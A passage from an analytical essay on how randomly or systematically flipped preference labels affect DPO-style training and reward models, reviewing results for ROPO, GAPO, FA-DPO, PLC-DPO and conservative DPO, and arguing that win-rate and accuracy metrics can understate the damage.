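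### What 40 percent more flips should do

As explained earlier, some random flips land on labels that were already wrong and correct them. If a share $b$ of the original labels is wrong and a researcher flips a share $n$, the new error rate $b'$ satisfies

$$1-2b' = (1-2b)(1-2n).$$

The last column of this table uses the rough formula from earlier, in which $N$ noisy labels are worth $N(1-2b')^2$ clean ones. Here $N$ is 61,100, the number of pairs in the UltraFeedback training set that Xu and colleagues used.

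| Wrong labels at the start | After 20% flips | After 40% flips | Worth in clean labels after 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% | 2,440 |
| 10% | 26% | 42% | 1,560 |
| 20% | 32% | 44% | 880 |
| 30% | 38% | 46% | 390 |
| 40% | 44% | 48% | 100 |

If the range of annotator noise that Liang and colleagues cite is right, their heaviest test, which flipped 40 percent of the labels, would have left 44 to 48 percent of them wrong, close to the 50 percent expected from random labels. Yet they report that their method, ROPO, lost at most 4 percent in win rate. The largest loss in their results is 3.4 points, from 91.1 to 87.7 percent, for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. On the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, Llama-2-7B even did slightly better when trained with the flips than without them, at 79.2 against 78.8 percent.

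### Why so little damage appears

An original error rate far below 20 to 40 percent can't be the whole explanation. The equation shows that flipping 40 percent of the labels shrinks the surplus of correct labels over wrong ones to a fifth of its size, whatever the original rate. By the rough formula, only 4 percent of the original information remains.

But 4 percent of a large dataset may be enough. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 10,000 examples or a tenth of a dataset were often sufficient for good results on RewardBench, the test set for reward models. Devanathan and colleagues found that DPO did as well on a quarter of their human labels as on all of them. Duan and colleagues' reward model, trained on 1,000 examples, matched an ordinary one trained on 20,000 on RewardBench. So the equivalent of 2,440 clean labels could plausibly train a decent model. The equivalent of 390 seems less likely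 to do nearly as well as the full dataset, so ROPO's results are some evidence against a starting error rate of 30 percent, at least by the standard the experiment used.

GPT-4 scored the responses in two of ROPO's three datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and also judged the trained models. The original labels may therefore contain few errors by GPT-4's standard, even if human readers would dispute many of them.

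TL;DR does have human labels, and ROPO's result there depended on long training. After one pass through the data, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 74.0 percent without flipped labels and 58.4 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped. After three passes, the model trained with flipped labels reached 78.0 percent. Some of this recovery may come from the new pairs that ROPO adds while filtering. An original response always wins in these pairs, so a swapped label can't make them wrong. On UltraFeedback, though, adding such pairs raised Mistral-7B's win rate by 1.6 points without flipped labels and lowered it by 0.4 points with 40 percent flipped, so they don't explain the stability there.

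The evaluation can also understate damage. On UltraFeedback, the opponent was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that plain DPO already beat about 91 percent of the time. When the win rate is this high, even a large change in quality changes it only slightly. In the Bradley-Terry model, a fall from 91.1 to 87.7 percent reflects the same loss in score as a fall from 50 to 41 percent against an equal opponent.

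Robustness looks weaker on a harder benchmark. *Learning Where It Matters* introduces GAPO, a method that gives less weight to a pair if a small change to the model would sharply reduce the pair's margin. With Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, GAPO won 35.7 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with no labels flipped and 27.8 percent with 20 percent flipped. This 7.9-point drop is about the same loss in Bradley-Terry score as ROPO's 3.4-point drop, although GAPO's labels had half as many flips.

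Sometimes evaluation scores hardly depend on the labels. Devanathan and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human labels and on labels from GPT-4 Turbo, and had GPT-4 grade its answers to MT-Bench on a ten-point scale. The model scored 6.75 before preference training.

| Labels and method | 0% flips | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, plain DPO | 6.72 | 6.76 | 6.73 | 6.70 | 6.58 |
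| Human labels, conservative DPO | 6.72 | 6.56 | 6.28 | 6.34 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo labels, plain DPO | 6.99 | 6.96 | 7.01 | 7.08 | 6.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo labels, conservative DPO | 6.99 | 6.73 | 6.31 | 6.37 | 5.46 |

Plain DPO did as well with half of the human labels flipped as it did with the original labels. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the original labels hadn't improved the model either. With GPT-4 Turbo's labels, the model improved by about the same amount even when three-quarters of the labels pointed the wrong way, so their direction can't have caused the improvement.

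In the same table, conservative DPO, which mixes in the reversed label, does worse than plain DPO at every flip rate above zero. Devanathan and colleagues tuned both methods further on human labels with 5 percent flips, and plain DPO stayed ahead. But the flips hadn't hurt plain DPO in these experiments, so there was no damage for conservative DPO to reduce. In experiments where flips did more harm, the results are mixed. Liang and colleagues also found that conservative DPO did far worse than plain DPO for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback (58.9 against 82.7 percent with 40 percent flips), but better for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR (43.0 against 35.2).

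Some experiments instead measure accuracy, the share of held-out labels that a model predicts correctly. Errors in those labels hide part of the damage. If a quarter of them were wrong at random, a true 10-point drop in accuracy would appear as a 5-point drop, by the earlier formula for how often a reward model matches its labels. The experimenter would have to check the held-out labels to notice.

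*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* concludes that reward models' performance is unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of the labels are flipped. It reports accuracy at 30 percent flips as a percentage of each model's best accuracy. Most values lie between 88 and 95 percent, but the model built on Llama-2-7B kept only 78.9 percent on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. Random guessing gets half of all pairs right, which would be 77 percent of the best accuracy if that were 65 percent. A model can therefore keep almost four-fifths of its best accuracy even if it has learned almost nothing.

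### When the flips follow a pattern

Random flips below 50 percent leave the correct answer in the majority on every kind of pair, so more data can overcome them. A shared bias can put the wrong answer in the majority on some kinds of pair, and more data then reinforces the mistake.

*Learning Where It Matters* compares flipping labels at random with flipping them to favour the shorter response. The experimenters trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues with some labels flipped. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out pairs.

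| Share flipped | Plain DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | Plain DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

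For plain DPO, flipping 10 percent of labels by length did more harm than flipping 40 percent at random. Dr. DPO, the method mentioned earlier, beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips, but it fell behind once flips by length reached 20 percent and did worse than guessing at 40 percent. GAPO held up better but ended level with plain DPO at 52.0 percent accuracy. Plain DPO's accuracy rose between 10 and 20 percent flips by length, which suggests that these figures vary by a few points from run to run. Dr. DPO's drop is too large for such variation to explain.

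Suppose, for example, that the longer response is better in 55 percent of pairs. Flipping 20 percent of labels at random leaves the longer response winning in 53 percent, so length remains a poor guide. If the same number of flips all fall on pairs that the longer response had won, it wins in only 35 percent. A model can then fit 65 percent of the labels by always preferring the shorter response, though this rule is right for only 45 percent of the pairs.

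Labels that follow a length rule are easy to fit. Dr. DPO gives the most weight to labels that the model already fits, so it probably ended up giving the most weight to the wrong labels.

Xu and colleagues tested their method, FA-DPO, on another pattern of label flips. FA-DPO estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. To create the flips, they took a randomly initialised formula that turns features such as response length into a flip probability. They adjusted it until the desired share of pairs had a probability above 80 percent, then reversed the labels on those pairs. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, with accuracy measured on unaltered test labels and win rates against the model before preference training. HH_Golden is the version of Anthropic's dialogues with responses that GPT-4 rewrote.

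| Dataset and method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, plain DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback, ROPO | 70.8 | 54.1 | 66.8 | 67.3 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 69.8 |
| HH_Golden, plain DPO | 98.9 | 58.6 | 87.0 | 26.9 |
| HH_Golden, ROPO | 98.8 | 62.0 | 70.5 | 49.2 |
| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6 | 98.8 | 88.7 | 78.6 |

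On UltraFeedback, ROPO's accuracy fell almost to chance while its win rate stayed the same. The method would look robust to anyone who checked only win rates, although the model had lost most of its ability to tell the better response from the worse. On HH_Golden, patterned flips at a 10 percent rate cut plain DPO's win rate from 87.0 to 34.1 percent, while its accuracy fell by only about 5 points. That drop in win rate is larger than the 30 points that Gao and colleagues reported for 10 points of noise.

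With a larger model, Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, ROPO's win rate dropped from 54.3 to 36.4 percent as patterned flips rose from 20 to 40 percent. In Liang and colleagues' own test with random flips, the same increase lowered the win rate by less than 1 point. The two tests measured win rates against different opponents, and Xu and colleagues' version of ROPO may not match the original, but the pattern in the flips probably accounts for some of the gap.

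FA-DPO's success also calls for some caution, because the noise in this test comes from the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses to detect it. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but its formula still had the right general form. They also did not fit the noise formula to any human mistakes. Before adding flips to UltraFeedback, they removed all training pairs with a score gap of 0.5 or less, about 31 percent of the set, and these are the pairs people are most likely to disagree about. The runs without flips kept these pairs, so the UltraFeedback columns differ in more than the flips. The experiment shows that the distribution of errors matters a great deal, but the distribution it used may be no closer to human error than random flips are.

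### Tests with real disagreement

Cho and colleagues come closer to testing real annotator noise by checking their method, PLC-DPO, on MultiPref. The method gives every pair a "tie" weight, which should be higher where people found no clear winner. The weight averaged 8.1 percent on pairs with unanimous annotators, 9.0 percent on pairs where they disagreed, and 10.0 percent on pairs that most of them called a tie. These averages are in the right order but span only 1.9 percentage points. Even when most people saw no winner, the method put about 90 percent of its weight on one response being better.

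Cho and colleagues also replaced up to 30 percent of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs of equally scored responses. As the share of ties rose from 0 to 30 percent, PLC-DPO's win rate against plain DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3 to 68.5 percent. RE-PO, Cao and colleagues' method, which allows for correct and flipped labels but not for ties, reached 51.6 percent. Forcing a choice between equally good responses resembles what many annotators have to do, so this noise is more natural than reversing a clear preference. But GPT-4 assigned the equal scores, and people might have preferred one of the responses.

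Another approach is to have a second judge label the same data and train a model on each set of labels, as Devanathan and colleagues did with human and GPT-4 Turbo labels. Three people then compared the two DPO models' answers to 160 prompts without knowing which model was which. By majority vote, they preferred the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels 63 times and the one trained on human labels 46 times, with 51 ties. The gap could be due to chance, and even a clear result wouldn't show which individual labels were wrong. Still, both sets contain the mistakes and habits of a real judge, which random flips don't reproduce.

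The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref offer a similar comparison. Dropping the minority labels barely changed the models' accuracy, so ordinary dissent among annotators seems to have done little harm by that measure.

### What random flips are good for

With random flips, unlike with natural data, researchers know exactly which labels are false, so they can check whether a method finds them. When 20 percent of labels were flipped, 30 percent of the fifth of pairs that GAPO weighted lowest had flipped labels. That is better than chance, but most of those pairs had not been flipped. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, 60 percent of the pairs with the highest losses under ROPO had flipped labels, compared with about 34 percent under DPO.

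Researchers can also raise the flip rate in steps while holding everything else constant, and others can repeat the test on a new method. If a method fails badly at a low rate, developers have good reason to avoid it. Cho and colleagues, for example, compared several methods with DPO trained on the original labels, using 80 questions from the Vicuna benchmark. Robust DPO won 49 percent of comparisons with 5 percent flips and 27 percent with 30 percent flips. PLC-DPO won 67 and 62 percent at the same flip rates. With so few questions, gaps of 5 points mean little, but the 35-point gap between the two methods at 30 percent flips is hard to dismiss.

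Liang and colleagues add an argument specific to preference data. In image classification, annotators may mislabel wolves as dogs more often than dogs as wolves, and researchers then need a separate error rate for each class. In a preference pair, the order of the two responses is arbitrary, and swapping them swaps the label, so different error rates for the two positions would be meaningless. This is a fair reason to ignore class-dependent noise, but it doesn't justify ignoring label flips that depend on the content of the responses.

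### Did the published figures shape these tests?

The range of 20 to 40 percent probably had little influence on how many labels researchers flipped. Liang and colleagues justify random flips by citing two papers on learning from noisy labels, from 2018 and 2020, both published before the range appeared. They also cite Gao and colleagues there, but for evidence that random flips do harm. *Learning Where It Matters* takes its protocol from Dr. DPO and doesn't cite Gao and colleagues. Many of the tests include 5 or 10 percent, below the range, and 40 percent is a natural maximum because random flips at 50 percent leave nothing to learn.

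Older practice explains these choices well enough, but the same percentage means something different for pairs. If a researcher replaces 40 percent of the labels in a ten-class image dataset with random ones, 64 percent are still correct and each wrong class gets about 4 percent, so the correct class is still 16 times as common as any other. That is mild noise for an image classifier. Flipping 40 percent of preference labels is severe for a preference model because it leaves only 60 correct labels for every 40 wrong ones.

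The published figures had more effect on how researchers presented the problem. Xu and colleagues open with the claim that 10 percent more flips can lower performance by 30 percent, then argue that the fixed flip rates in earlier work are unrealistic. Gao and colleagues had measured that 30-point drop using noise they generated themselves, including flips at a fixed rate.
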